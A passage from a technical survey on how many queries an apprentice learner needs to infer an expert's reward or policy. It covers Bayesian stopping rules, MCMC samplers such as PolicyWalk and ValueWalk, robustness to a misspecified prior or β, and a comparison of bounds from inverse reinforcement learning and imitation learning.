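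A more useful guarantee for limiting the number of queries compares how many the greedy learner and the best plan need to reach the same goal. Golovin and Krause originally published a proof that the greedy learner's average is larger by at most a logarithmic factor, about ln(1/p) + 1 for finding the true candidate, where p is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause replaced the result with a weaker one, in which the factor is the square of a logarithm and the problem must satisfy a stronger form of adaptive submodularity.

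### Asking only until one decision fits

An apprentice doesn't need to identify the true reward, since one policy may be good enough for many rewards. Javdani and colleagues (2014) studied a general version of this problem, in which each hypothesis has one or more acceptable decisions and the learner stops once a single decision is acceptable under all the remaining hypotheses. For an apprentice, the hypotheses are candidate rewards and the decisions are policies. A policy is acceptable under a reward if its regret under that reward is at most ε.

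The groups of rewards under which each policy is acceptable overlap, which was also an obstacle to a logarithmic bound for near-optimal policies. Checking pairs of rewards is therefore not enough to show that they all share an acceptable policy. If policies 1 and 2 are acceptable under one reward, 2 and 3 under another, and 1 and 3 under a third, then every pair of rewards shares an acceptable policy, but no policy is acceptable under all three.

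Javdani and colleagues therefore work with larger sets. The learner lists every set of k hypotheses that share no acceptable decision, and weights each set by the product of its members' probabilities. An answer removes every set containing a hypothesis that the answer rules out, and the learner asks the question that removes the most weight on average. When no sets remain, at least one decision is acceptable under all the remaining hypotheses.

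It is enough for k to be one more than the largest number of decisions that any hypothesis accepts. If every decision that a remaining hypothesis accepts is rejected by at least one other remaining hypothesis, then that hypothesis and one rejecting hypothesis per decision form a set of at most k hypotheses. There is no decision that all of them accept, so the learner still has a set to remove.

This measure of progress is adaptively submodular. Javdani and colleagues concluded that the greedy learner needs at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions on average as the best plan. They relied on Golovin and Krause's original theorem, so the flaw affects this factor as well.

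Even without the flaw, the factor can be too large to be useful for policies. In the example with ten states and four actions, allowing one mistake makes 31 policies acceptable under each of the 4¹⁰ rewards. With k = 32, the guarantee allows about 445 times as many questions as the best plan, although a perfect expert can reveal the whole policy with ten questions. The learner would also have to list an infeasibly large number of sets.

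A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with positive probability, so no answer rules out a reward completely. Under the stopping rule, the learner therefore never stops unless one policy suits every reward from the start. The PAC criterion avoids this by letting the learner ignore rewards with a total posterior probability of at most δ, but the guarantee does not cover this modified stopping rule.

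## Running the procedure and deciding when to stop

A learner with a prior, a model of the expert and an acquisition function runs the following loop:

1. Draw samples from the posterior over rewards, given all the answers so far.
2. Form the apprentice policy, for example by taking the action that is optimal in the most samples.
3. Compute the policy's regret under each sampled reward. The share of samples with regret above ε estimates P(R > ε | D).
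4. If this probability is at most δ, stop and return the policy.
5. Otherwise, ask the query with the highest score, add the answer to D and go back to step 1.

The test in step 3 works for any policy. For instance, Trinh and colleagues apply it to the policy that is optimal for the most probable reward. The designer should also set a maximum number of queries. If the learner reaches that limit before its policy passes the test, it can still report the smallest ε that the policy meets.

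### Sampling the posterior

The posterior over rewards rarely has a simple formula, so the learner draws samples with a Markov chain. The chain moves from one candidate reward to another in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. PolicyWalk, the method that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, places the rewards on a fine grid and repeats three steps:

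1. Pick a neighbouring reward on the grid at random.
2. Check whether the current optimal policy is still optimal under the new reward. If it isn't, repair it with a few rounds of planning.
3. Move to the new reward with probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to the old one's, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.

Suppose the delivery cart's expert has answered "left" once at junction 1. Rewards that favour left there are now four times as probable as those that favour right. The chain accepts a quarter of proposed moves from a reward that favours left to one that favours right, and all proposed moves in the other direction, so it spends four fifths of its time on rewards that favour left.

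Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, provided that the largest possible reward, R_max, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The step count in the proof contains the factor e^(4βN R_max/(1 − γ)), which is e^400 with ten states, β = 1, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9. Scaling the rewards down does not reduce this factor, because the expert's choices depend on β times the reward, so the learner must scale β up to describe the same expert. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the condition on R_max is no real restriction because scaling all the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this argument does not account for the change in β.

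PolicyWalk is also slow, because it has to plan again whenever the optimal policy changes. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q* values and computes the reward that would produce them:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′

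For the cart, suppose the proposed values are 1.9 and 0.9 at junction 1, and 1 and 0 at junction 2. The two turns at junction 1 then have rewards of 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The learner evaluates the prior at the resulting reward function, corrects for the change of variables, and multiplies the result by the probability of the expert's answers. This calculation is smooth enough for the learner to use its gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which can propose distant candidates that are still likely.

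Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so researchers compare methods by the time they take per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw. Bajgar and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, on three grids:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
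| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and about 13 minutes with ValueWalk. But ValueWalk does not suit every problem. In their 2024 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues went back to PolicyWalk for a grid with only three unknown rewards, probably because those three rewards determine all the Q* values, so almost none of the sets of values that ValueWalk proposes would correspond to a possible reward.

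### How many samples the test needs

If the true probability is p and the learner has M independent samples, its estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For p = 0.1 and M = 500, this is √(0.09/500) ≈ 0.013.

An error of this size matters when the true probability is close to δ. After two "left" answers at each junction, the probability that the cart's policy has a regret above 0.5 is 0.114, so the learner should not stop if δ = 0.1. If it estimates this probability from 500 samples and stops whenever at most 10% of them give a regret above 0.5, it will stop wrongly about 18% of the time.

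Trinh and colleagues correct for this with the binomial distribution. They limit how many samples can exceed ε before the learner may stop, so that a policy whose true probability of exceeding ε is above δ would pass at most 5% of the time. For δ = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| Independent samples | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Most samples above ε that allow a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.042 | 1 (2%) |
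| 500 | 0.013 | 38 (7.6%) |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 464 (9.3%) |

With a limit of 38, the cart's learner wrongly stops after two answers at each junction only 0.3% of the time, but it sometimes asks more questions than it needs to. After a third "left" at junction 1, the true probability is 0.073 and the policy is good enough, but the learner still fails its own test about 37% of the time. More samples would reduce these failures, using computing time instead of the expert's time.

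A smaller δ requires more samples. Even if no sample exceeds ε, the learner needs about 3/δ samples to be 95% confident that the probability of exceeding ε is below δ. That is 299 samples for δ = 0.01 and about three million for δ = one in a million.

If the posterior probabilities were exact, the learner could check them after every answer without weakening the guarantee. But when it estimates them from fresh samples each time, repeated checks add to the risk of a false stop, because each one could pass by chance. Five checks, each with an 18% chance of a false stop, would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

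*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) addresses this in a related problem, where a learner searches for the best input to a resource-intensive function and stops once it is within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ. Wilson splits δ into two parts, one for uncertainty in the model and one for errors in the estimates, and divides the second part among all the checks. With δ = 0.1, equal halves and 150 checks, each check may make an error with probability 0.05/150 ≈ 0.0003. If no sample exceeds ε, 157 independent samples are enough to stop, compared with 59 for a single check at the 5% level. Wilson's learner also draws samples in batches and stops sampling once the result is clear, which reduces computation when the policy is far from the threshold. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei,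 2026) gets the same kind of guarantee from a proven bound on the regret of one widely used search method.

A learner that uses the same samples to choose and test its policy will also be too optimistic, because the policy suits those samples better than the posterior as a whole. Using half of the samples to choose the policy and the other half to test it removes this bias.

### The 2025 gridworld experiments

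Bajgar and colleagues tested their acquisition functions in three kinds of grid. They generated 16 random instances of each kind and made 150 queries per run, with γ = 0.9. The agent could stay put or move in one of four directions, and a random action replaced its chosen one 10% of the time.

| World | Unknown rewards | Starting cells | β | Answers | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 with a jail | 3 obstacle types | Not restricted to two | 4 | Trajectories | 100 |
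| 10 × 10 random | One per cell | 2 | 4 | Single actions | 500 |
| 8 × 8 random | One per cell | Any, equally likely | 2 | Single actions, or trajectories of up to 5 steps | 250 |

In the first world, the learner using the action-entropy score always chose the jail for its queries and learned nothing useful. With either Reward-EIG or the regret-based score, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances.

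The methods differed most clearly in the 10 × 10 world. The visit-weighted rule, νPAC-EIG, reached zero true regret and a (0.1, 0.1)-PAC policy by query 50. This tolerance is strict, since the reward in a single cell could reach about 10. About 81 of the 100 cells did not end the run, so even a perfect expert would have needed to give about 81 answers to cover them all. The learner needed fewer answers because an agent that starts in one of two cells can ignore much of the grid.

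Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well there as Reward-EIG and value at risk, and all three had higher regret than the weighted version. The theorem on the number of queries covers plain PAC-EIG, not the weighted version. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that the weighting lowered the regret. In the 8 × 8 world, where the agent could start anywhere, value at risk roughly matched both new rules, and the other older methods did worse. Action entropy made little progress after about 50 queries because it kept choosing cells where several actions were almost equally good.

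These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated experts followed the learner's assumed model exactly, including its value of β, and the rewards in the random worlds were drawn from the learner's prior. There were also only sixteen instances, so even a method that succeeded in all of them could have a failure rate of up to 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

Sampling takes about 5 minutes per query on a single processor thread, so 50 queries in the 10 × 10 world take about four hours, and the expert spends most of that time waiting. The learner discarded its samples and restarted the chain at every step.

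Because every run continued to 150 queries, the experiments show when a policy met the criterion but not how reliable it is to stop at that point. Trinh and colleagues tested that reliability for a stopping rule based on normalised regret and 95% confidence. They compared it with two simpler rules, which were to stop when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations, or when it agreed with a held-out set of demonstrations. In their gridworld and driving tasks, the regret rule was right almost every time about whether the policy was good enough. The first simpler rule made many more mistakes, because a policy can also stay the same when the last few demonstrations are redundant. The second needed at least a third more demonstrations than the regret rule, partly because the held-out demonstrations could not be used for learning.

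They also ran a study with 11 people, who made suboptimal choices in 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. With a tolerance of 0.3, the regret test stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states and 25% of the driving task's. The simpler rules needed demonstrations in between 45% and 69% of states. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants chose which states to demonstrate, and the learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulations with randomly chosen states. When Trinh and colleagues let the learner choose states by value at risk in simulation, it needed only about 13% fewer demonstrations than with random choice.

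### The proved bound beside the experiments

For the 10 × 10 world with ε = δ = 0.1, the general upper bound has |S| = 100, |A| = 5 and β(1 − γ)ε = 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04:

4 ln 3 × 100² × 5³ × 4⁴ / (0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.04))²) ≈ 9 × 10¹²

The weighted rule needed about 50 queries, roughly 180 billion times fewer than nine trillion. Answering nine trillion queries at one per second would take about 290,000 years.

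The terms that depend on the number of actions contribute a factor of 32,000, and the square of the number of states contributes another 10,000. The small threshold contributes about 650, because the proof allows for a serious error that loses only 0.01 in any one state, and an expert with β = 4 would hardly reveal such an error. In a typical random grid, the important errors lose much more, and the expert's answers reveal them quickly.

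The bound is too large to use for planning a query budget, but it proves that the expected number of queries is finite for every prior, which sixteen successful simulations can't prove.

A designer can simulate the procedure to plan how many queries to allow. Each simulated run draws a reward from the prior, generates the expert's answers from the assumed model, and counts the queries until the learner stops. If T is the largest count in 99 simulated runs, the real run will finish within T queries with probability at least 0.99, because each of the 100 runs is equally likely to be the longest. This holds only if the prior and the model of the expert are right. On a machine with 128 processor threads, like the one Bajgar and colleagues used, 99 runs of 50 queries in the 10 × 10 world would take a little over four hours.

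### When the stopping test is wrong

The learner computes P(R > ε | D) from its own model, so an error in the model also affects the stopping test. Wilson warns that such a rule may stop much too soon or far too late if the model is bad.

**Poor posterior samples.** If the chain explores only part of the posterior, the learner will underestimate how much regret varies and stop too early. A standard check is to run several chains and compute R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains have similar distributions. In the 9-state grid, ValueWalk's R̂ was 1.01 or less for every reward after 1,000 samples. R̂ can't detect a region that all the chains have missed, so they should start far apart.

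Variational methods are faster but carry a similar risk. They fit a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One of them, AVRIL, gave such a narrow distribution in the 9-state grid that the true rewards of both the goal and the cell to avoid were extremely unlikely under it. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a variational method for active learning and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable.

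The simulated runs that set the budget can also test the sampler. The designer knows the true reward in each run, so they can count how often the final policy's regret exceeds ε. If this happens in clearly more than a fraction δ of runs, the sampler or the code is at fault. This check can't reveal an incorrect prior or β, because the simulation uses the same prior and β as the learner.

**A prior that excludes the true reward.** Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Suppose the cart's designer assumes that the good turn is on the same side at both junctions, which leaves two candidates. The good turn is actually left at junction 1 and right at junction 2. Questions at the two junctions seem equally informative to the learner, so it may ask only at junction 1. After two "left" answers, it calculates a 1 in 17 chance of error and stops asking. Its policy turns left at both junctions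 and is certain to lose 0.9.

The designer can detect this by asking extra questions and comparing the answers with the learner's predictions. The learner predicts that the expert will turn left at junction 2 with probability 0.76, while the true probability is 0.2. Suppose the designer asks there five times and raises an alarm if the expert turns left at most once. The alarm would go off about 5% of the time if the model were right, but here it goes off 74% of the time. The extra questions should include states where the learner's predictions are already confident, since the learner would not query those itself.

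**A wrong β.** In the two-action example, suppose the learner assumes that β × gap = 1 and stops when one action leads by three answers. It then states an error probability of

1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

Now suppose the expert's true β is half as large, so that β × gap = 0.5. The expert picks the better action with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731, and the odds of a correct answer are e^0.5 to 1. Every run that ends with the better action three ahead has a mirror image, with all the answers swapped, that ends with the worse action three ahead. The first run contains three more correct answers than the second, so it is (e^0.5)³ = e^1.5 times as likely. The true error probability is therefore

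1 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.182

The learner's reported error is 4.7%, but its actual error is 18%. It asks 7.8 questions on average, up from 5.9 with the expert it assumes, but it would need a lead of six and about 22 questions to bring the actual error down to no more than 4.7%.

The discrepancy grows as δ shrinks. At a lead of 14, the stated error is slightly under one in a million, and the true error is 1/(1 + e⁷), or about one in 1,100.

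Assuming too small a β is safer. A learner that assumes β × gap is 0.5 when it is really 1 waits for a lead of six, asks 12.9 questions on average instead of 5.9, and makes an error only 0.25% of the time. A designer who is unsure of β should therefore choose a value at the low end of the plausible range and accept the extra queries.

Trinh and colleagues recommend estimating the expert's reliability before the demonstrations begin. In their simulations, the regret test wrongly stopped less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. A calibration test works best with questions whose right answer the designer knows and where a mistake would lose a fair amount of reward. If the gap in these questions is three times that in the two-action example, the assumed expert would make a mistake 4.7% of the time and the real one 18%. A designer who asks 20 such questions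 and rejects the assumed β after three or more mistakes would detect the less reliable expert 73% of the time and wrongly reject a correct β about 7% of the time.

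## Query counts when there is no prior to rely on

A designer who distrusts the prior can drop it and require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward. The learner then starts from a set of candidate rewards without probabilities, and the size of the set replaces the prior's entropy.

Suppose the set contains M policies, including the expert's, and the learner sees what a perfect expert does in n random states. A policy that disagrees with the expert in more than a share ε of states will match all n answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). At most M policies are that bad, so the probability that any of them matches every answer is at most M e^(−εn). This falls to δ when

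n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 1,000 policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 100 answers. The term ln M is also the entropy of a uniform prior over M candidates. If the set of candidates is infinite, its volume or dimension replaces M.

Many learners in this literature also have to discover how their environment works, or cannot choose what the expert shows them, and both conditions affect how many queries they need.

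### Learning how the world works as well

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that knows neither the expert's policy nor the transition probabilities. Each sample shows the expert's action in a state and the next state after an action the learner chooses. The learner uses these samples to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set should contain a reward whose optimal policy has regret of at most ε under the true one.

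The proof traces errors in the reward to two sources:

error in r(s, a) ≤ H R_max × (error in the expert's policy + error in the transition probabilities)

H is the number of steps in an episode and R_max is the largest reward per step. After n samples of an action in a state at a given step, both errors are of order 1/√n, so the confidence interval for that reward has a width of about H R_max/√n. Summing the widths over H steps gives H² R_max/√n. To reduce this to ε, the learner needs about H⁴R_max²/ε² samples for each of the H|S||A| combinations of step, state and action, for a total of order H⁵R_max²|S||A|/ε².

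Metelli and colleagues (2021) had proved a similar bound for a learner that can request a sample from any state. According to Lindner and colleagues, that earlier bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which corresponds to H⁴, and the newer bound has an extra factor of H because it allows the reward to change from step to step. The newer algorithm, AceIRL, has to reach a state before it can learn anything there. It plans routes to states where its confidence intervals are wide, and its worst-case bound is the same as if it could sample any state directly.

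These bounds are loose. In the example with ten states and four actions, suppose an episode has ten steps, each reward is at most 1, the tolerance is 1 and δ = 0.05. A learner that samples evenly and stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough would need about 1.4 billion samples. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, AceIRL needed 10,780 samples to bring a normalised regret below 0.4, while random exploration needed 17,840 and a learner that could sample from anywhere needed 1,900.

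Most of these queries are needed because the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. If it does know them, the second error is zero. If the expert also takes the same action every time in a given state and step, the first error disappears after one answer for each state-step pair, or at most H|S| answers in total.

Those H|S| answers meet the paper's target even when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner can assign a reward of R_max to the expert's action and 0 to all others. The expert's policy is then the only optimal one, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the learner copies the expert and has no regret. The paper adds a second condition to keep the estimated set from being too large, but a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. The 1/ε² bound is therefore not a minimum for this target. Lindner and colleagues leave lower bounds to later work.

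The feasible set also contains only rewards under which every action the expert ever takes is optimal. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with some probability, so only rewards that make all actions equally good would be feasible. The bound therefore does not help with such an expert.

### Corrections across many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that does a series of tasks for the same person. The person has a fixed, unknown reward θ for each state, between −1 and 1, and each task adds a known reward R. In driving, for example, θ might reward courtesy to others and R might reward parking the car. The agent knows the dynamics of each task.

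If the agent can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It builds a world where the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state worth 0, and sets R(s) to test a particular value. If the person stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if the person moves, it is at most 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values in every state at once, so seven demonstrations determine θ to within 0.01. The number of states doesn't affect this count, but only because each demonstration shows what the person does in every state.

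Usually the agent has to take tasks as they come. It then proposes a policy for each one, and the person steps in only if the policy loses more than ε. Amin and colleagues bound the number of these corrections with the ellipsoid method:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and plan as if its centre were θ.
2. If the person corrects the policy, compare the two behaviours. The person's is better under θ, but it is no better under the centre of the ellipsoid, because the agent's policy was optimal there.
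3. θ must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. Discard the other half, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

With d unknown reward values, each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). The method never discards a reward within ε/2 of θ in every state, so the volume cannot shrink for ever. Comparing the first and last volumes gives

corrections ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

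For d = 10, the upper bound is about 1,065 corrections at ε = 0.1 and 1,571 at ε = 0.01. The logarithm of a set's volume is the entropy of a uniform distribution over it, so this volume argument is a worst-case version of the earlier entropy argument. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any agent to need on the order of d ln(1/ε) corrections, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about d.

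We cannot tell from the bound when the corrections will happen. An agent may complete a thousand tasks without needing a correction and then get the next one wrong, so the person must keep checking. The person must also never make a mistake, because one wrong correction could cause the agent to permanently discard the true reward.

The bound also depends on each correction revealing how often the person's policy visits each state. If the person shows only a single trajectory, chance affects what the agent sees, so the agent has to combine a batch of corrections before each cut. The bound then grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. In this version, the person has to start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it.

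### Ratings whose number does not depend on ε

Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, ask a person to rate actions as good or bad. Their bound on the number of ratings is of order H dim²/Δ², ignoring logarithms, and does not contain ε. The term dim measures how complex the person's pattern of answers can be, and is about d when the answers depend linearly on d known features.

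This is possible under the assumptions that the true reward is always 0 or 1 and that the person gives the right rating with probability greater than 1/2 + Δ. With enough answers, a learner can therefore recover the reward exactly, which is good enough for any tolerance.

The learner first explores the world without asking anything and collects a pool of states and actions. It then picks questions from the pool one by one, each time taking the question on which two possible answer patterns can differ most while still nearly agreeing on the questions already picked. After about dim²/Δ² questions, any two patterns that nearly agree on the picked questions differ by at most Δ everywhere in the pool, which is too little to turn a good rating into a bad one. The learner picks the questions without using the answers, so the expert can rate them all in one batch.

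The tolerance ε still affects the exploration phase, where the number of episodes grows as 1/ε². A learner that already knows its environment can skip this phase.

The delivery cart example satisfies similar assumptions, with Δ just under 0.3. Any wrong turn loses at least 0.9, so the earlier plan of seven questions at junction 1 and five at junction 2 works for every tolerance below 0.9.

When the person's answers have no known structure, a simpler method gives a better bound than Kong and Yang's formula. In the example with ten states and four actions, there are 40 ratings to learn if they do not change from step to step. If the person is right 80% of the time and δ = 0.05, the learner can ask for each rating 38 times and follow the majority, for 1,520 answers in total. Kong and Yang's formula contains the square of dim, which is 40 here, so it gives the better bound only if dim is much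 smaller than the number of ratings.

A Boltzmann-rational expert violates the second assumption when two actions are nearly tied. If their values differ by ε, Δ can be only about βε/4. This turns 1/Δ² into 16/(βε)², so the count depends on ε again. AceIRL has a second bound that similarly depends on the gap between the best action and the others. If the learner updates its exploration plan often enough, that bound hardly grows as ε shrinks.

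The number of yes-or-no answers needed also depends on which questions the learner may ask. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) shows this for classification. For each random case it sees, the learner can ask once whether the correct label is in a particular set. The allowed sets are fixed in advance. If we treat states as cases and best actions as labels, this is a one-step version of the apprentice's problem.

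Hutton and colleagues define a query dimension D, which measures how hard it is to tell the remaining labels apart in each case and adds up the results. With four possible actions, each unrelated state adds 3 to D if the learner can only ask about one action at a time, and 2 if it can ask about any set of actions. For ten such states, D is 30 or 20. To be right in all but a share ε of cases, the learner needs at least on the order of D/ε questions, and on the order of D²/ε are enough, ignoring logarithms. If the allowed questions can always split the remaining labels roughly in half, on the order of D/ε are enough. The factor 1/ε arises because the cases come at random. In the ten-state example, a learner that could choose the states and ask a perfect expert would need at most 30 or 20 questions, depending on which questions are allowed.

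### Demonstrations without a reward model

In imitation learning, the learner only has to earn almost as much reward as the expert, and it does not try to infer the reward function. In the simplest version, it gets a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot ask the expert about anything else.

Rare states make it hard to learn from demonstrations. Suppose there are ten states, nine of them rare, and each demonstration shows one action in one state. If each rare state comes up with probability 0.01, a learner with 100 demonstrations has a 0.37 probability of never seeing a particular rare state, and it must then guess among four actions there. If a wrong action loses 1, the learner's expected loss is 9 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.75 ≈ 0.025. With 1,000 demonstrations and rare states that are ten times rarer, the loss is about 0.0025. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an expected loss of ε is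 therefore proportional to 1/ε in the worst case. A learner that could choose which states to ask about would need only ten answers, one for each state.

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) collect the known bounds for longer episodes, with rewards scaled to total at most 1. For a deterministic expert, they credit Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) with matching upper and lower bounds of order H|S|/ε demonstrations. The factor H appears because the learner can meet an unfamiliar state at any step, and one mistake can spoil the rest of the episode. A later method that also learns the dynamics by acting in the world needs only √H |S|/ε demonstrations.

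If the expert's behaviour is random, the lower bound becomes σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. For example, suppose the better of two actions earns 1, the other earns 0, and the expert picks the better one 51% of the time. Choosing at random earns 0.5 on average, so a learner that must come within 0.005 of the expert's 0.51 has to find out which action is better. To identify it correctly with 95% probability, the learner needs about 6,800 answers from the expert.

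Upper bounds for large worlds usually assume that the expert's policy belongs to a class of M policies, and contain ln M. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces ln M with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. The paper studies questions with many acceptable answers, such as mathematics problems, where it may be easy to describe which solutions are correct but hard to describe which one a particular person will write.

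For answers that are either right or wrong and a demonstrator who is always right, a voting rule shows why ln M is enough:

1. Give each of the M candidate rewards a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer accepted by the candidates with the most total weight.
3. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, drop every candidate that rejects it. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's answer.

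The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had the most support, so the candidates left after the drop weigh no more than those that accepted it. Doubling then adds at most the weight of the candidates that rejected the learner's answer. But the weight of the true reward doubles each time the learner is wrong, so the learner makes at most log₂ M mistakes, which means at most nine with 1,000 candidates. If the learner sees m demonstrations and then keeps the rule from a randomly chosen point in the sequence, its average error rate is at most log₂ M / m.

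Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of order ln M/ε for an optimal demonstrator and ln M/ε² for one who may be far from optimal. They also show that the usual method, which picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, can fail with only two candidates. Suppose only the answer 0 is correct under one candidate, while both 0 and 1 are correct under the other. If the demonstrator always answers 0, both candidates fit the demonstrations, and the usual method may answer 1 on a new question. The voting rule answers 0 because 0 is correct under both candidates.

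Their result covers single decisions. They note that an older method by Syed and Schapire (2007) gives the 1/ε² version for several steps if the learner knows the transition probabilities.

### When asking helps more than watching

An imitation learner that can question the expert avoids the problem of rare states, but researchers have struggled to determine how much asking helps in general. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which the apparent advantage of asking disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. They find that the advantage returns if the learner can represent only the expert's value function, which gives the value of each action when the expert takes over afterwards.

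Suppose two first moves are equally good, and the expert chooses between them in a pattern too complicated for the learner to represent. The learner can earn just as much by always making the same move, but this may lead to states that the demonstrations never cover. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with only demonstrations may need on the order of |S|/ε demonstrations, even with two steps and two candidate value functions. In the worlds used in their proof, one expert query in a state the expert never visits is enough.

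The OVI algorithm learns one step of the episode at a time. It follows the policy it has learned so far, queries the expert in the states it reaches, and looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate value function. It then keeps that policy for the step and moves on to the next. With M candidate value functions and a total reward of at most 1, an improved version needs on the order of H³ ln M/ε² expert answers, though it must act in the environment many more times than that.

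In simulations on four standard control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the learner a smaller neural network than the expert's. OVI still performed well with the smallest networks, but methods that copy the expert's actions, including one that queries the expert, got worse.

Such a learner can need many rounds of interaction even when the class of possible rewards is small. Viano and colleagues construct two-step worlds where the learner knows the reward exactly but still needs on the order of |S|/ε rounds, because it does not know where its actions lead. An agent with a complete model of such a world could plan the best policy without any queries. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their bounds, in which demonstrations help with the reward and interaction helps with the dynamics.

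Querying the expert can also be of little use if the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a thesis by a different Li, shows this with an environment shaped like a binary tree. A policy can earn the full reward either by following a hidden path or by going almost anywhere and then taking the right action in whichever of about 2^H final states it reaches. The learner's class has one policy for each possible hidden path, so it contains an optimal policy.

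The expert in this world can state the exact value of any action, but because it knows the right action in every final state, it rates all the early moves as equally good. Its ratings therefore give the learner no information about the hidden path. The learner has to check the paths one by one or learn the right actions in the final states, and with 20 binary choices there are about a million paths. If the expert's policy is in the class, an existing method needs only about H² ln(M/δ)/ε² rounds, with one question per action in each round.

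This lower bound also assumes that the agent doesn't know the environment in advance. The hidden path leads to a state that no other path reaches, so an agent that knew where each path led could find the hidden one immediately. Li also cites a more favourable result for learning from demonstrations alone, in which the extra loss depends on how closely the best policy in the class can reproduce the expert's trajectories.

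### Comparing the counts

The next table leaves out constants and most logarithms. M is the number of candidates in the relevant class, and the imitation bounds assume a total reward of at most 1.

| Result | What it counts | Access to the world | Target | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Expert actions with transitions | Samples from any state | A good reward for a known target world | states × actions / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
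| Lindner and colleagues | Expert actions with transitions | Must travel to each state | A reward that gives a regret of at most ε | H⁵ × states × actions / ε² |
| Amin and colleagues, chosen tasks | Complete policies | Known, and the agent designs it | Reward within ε in every state | ln(1/ε) |
| Amin and colleagues, given tasks | Corrections | Known | Loss of at most ε in every other task | d² ln(d/ε), and at least d ln(1/ε) |
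| Kong and Yang | Good-or-bad ratings | Explores before asking | Regret of at most ε | H dim²/Δ² |
| Hutton and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers | Random cases, one step | Correct label in all but a share ε of cases | Between D/ε and D²/ε |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Demonstrated episodes | None | Expert's return within ε | H × states / ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | Demonstrated answers | Random questions, one step | Demonstrator's return within ε | ln M/ε, or ln M/ε² if the demonstrator errs |
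| Viano and colleagues | Expert actions on the learner's path | Acts in an unknown world | Expert's return within ε | H³ ln M/ε² |
| Li, expert outside the class | Exact action values or samples | Samples from any state | Return within 1/4 of the best | At least M, which can be about 2^H |

The answers counted in the last column differ in size, so a smaller number does not mean less work for the expert. Suppose a learner knows how its world works and wants the best action in each of ten unrelated states with four actions. A perfect expert can provide this with one answer by writing down a complete policy, with ten by naming the action in each state, or with 20 by answering yes-or-no questions about sets of actions. If the states come up at random and the learner accepts mistakes in a tenth of cases, the formula at the start of this section gives 169 answers for δ = 0.05. The learner needed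 1,520 good-or-bad ratings when they came from a person who is right 80% of the time.

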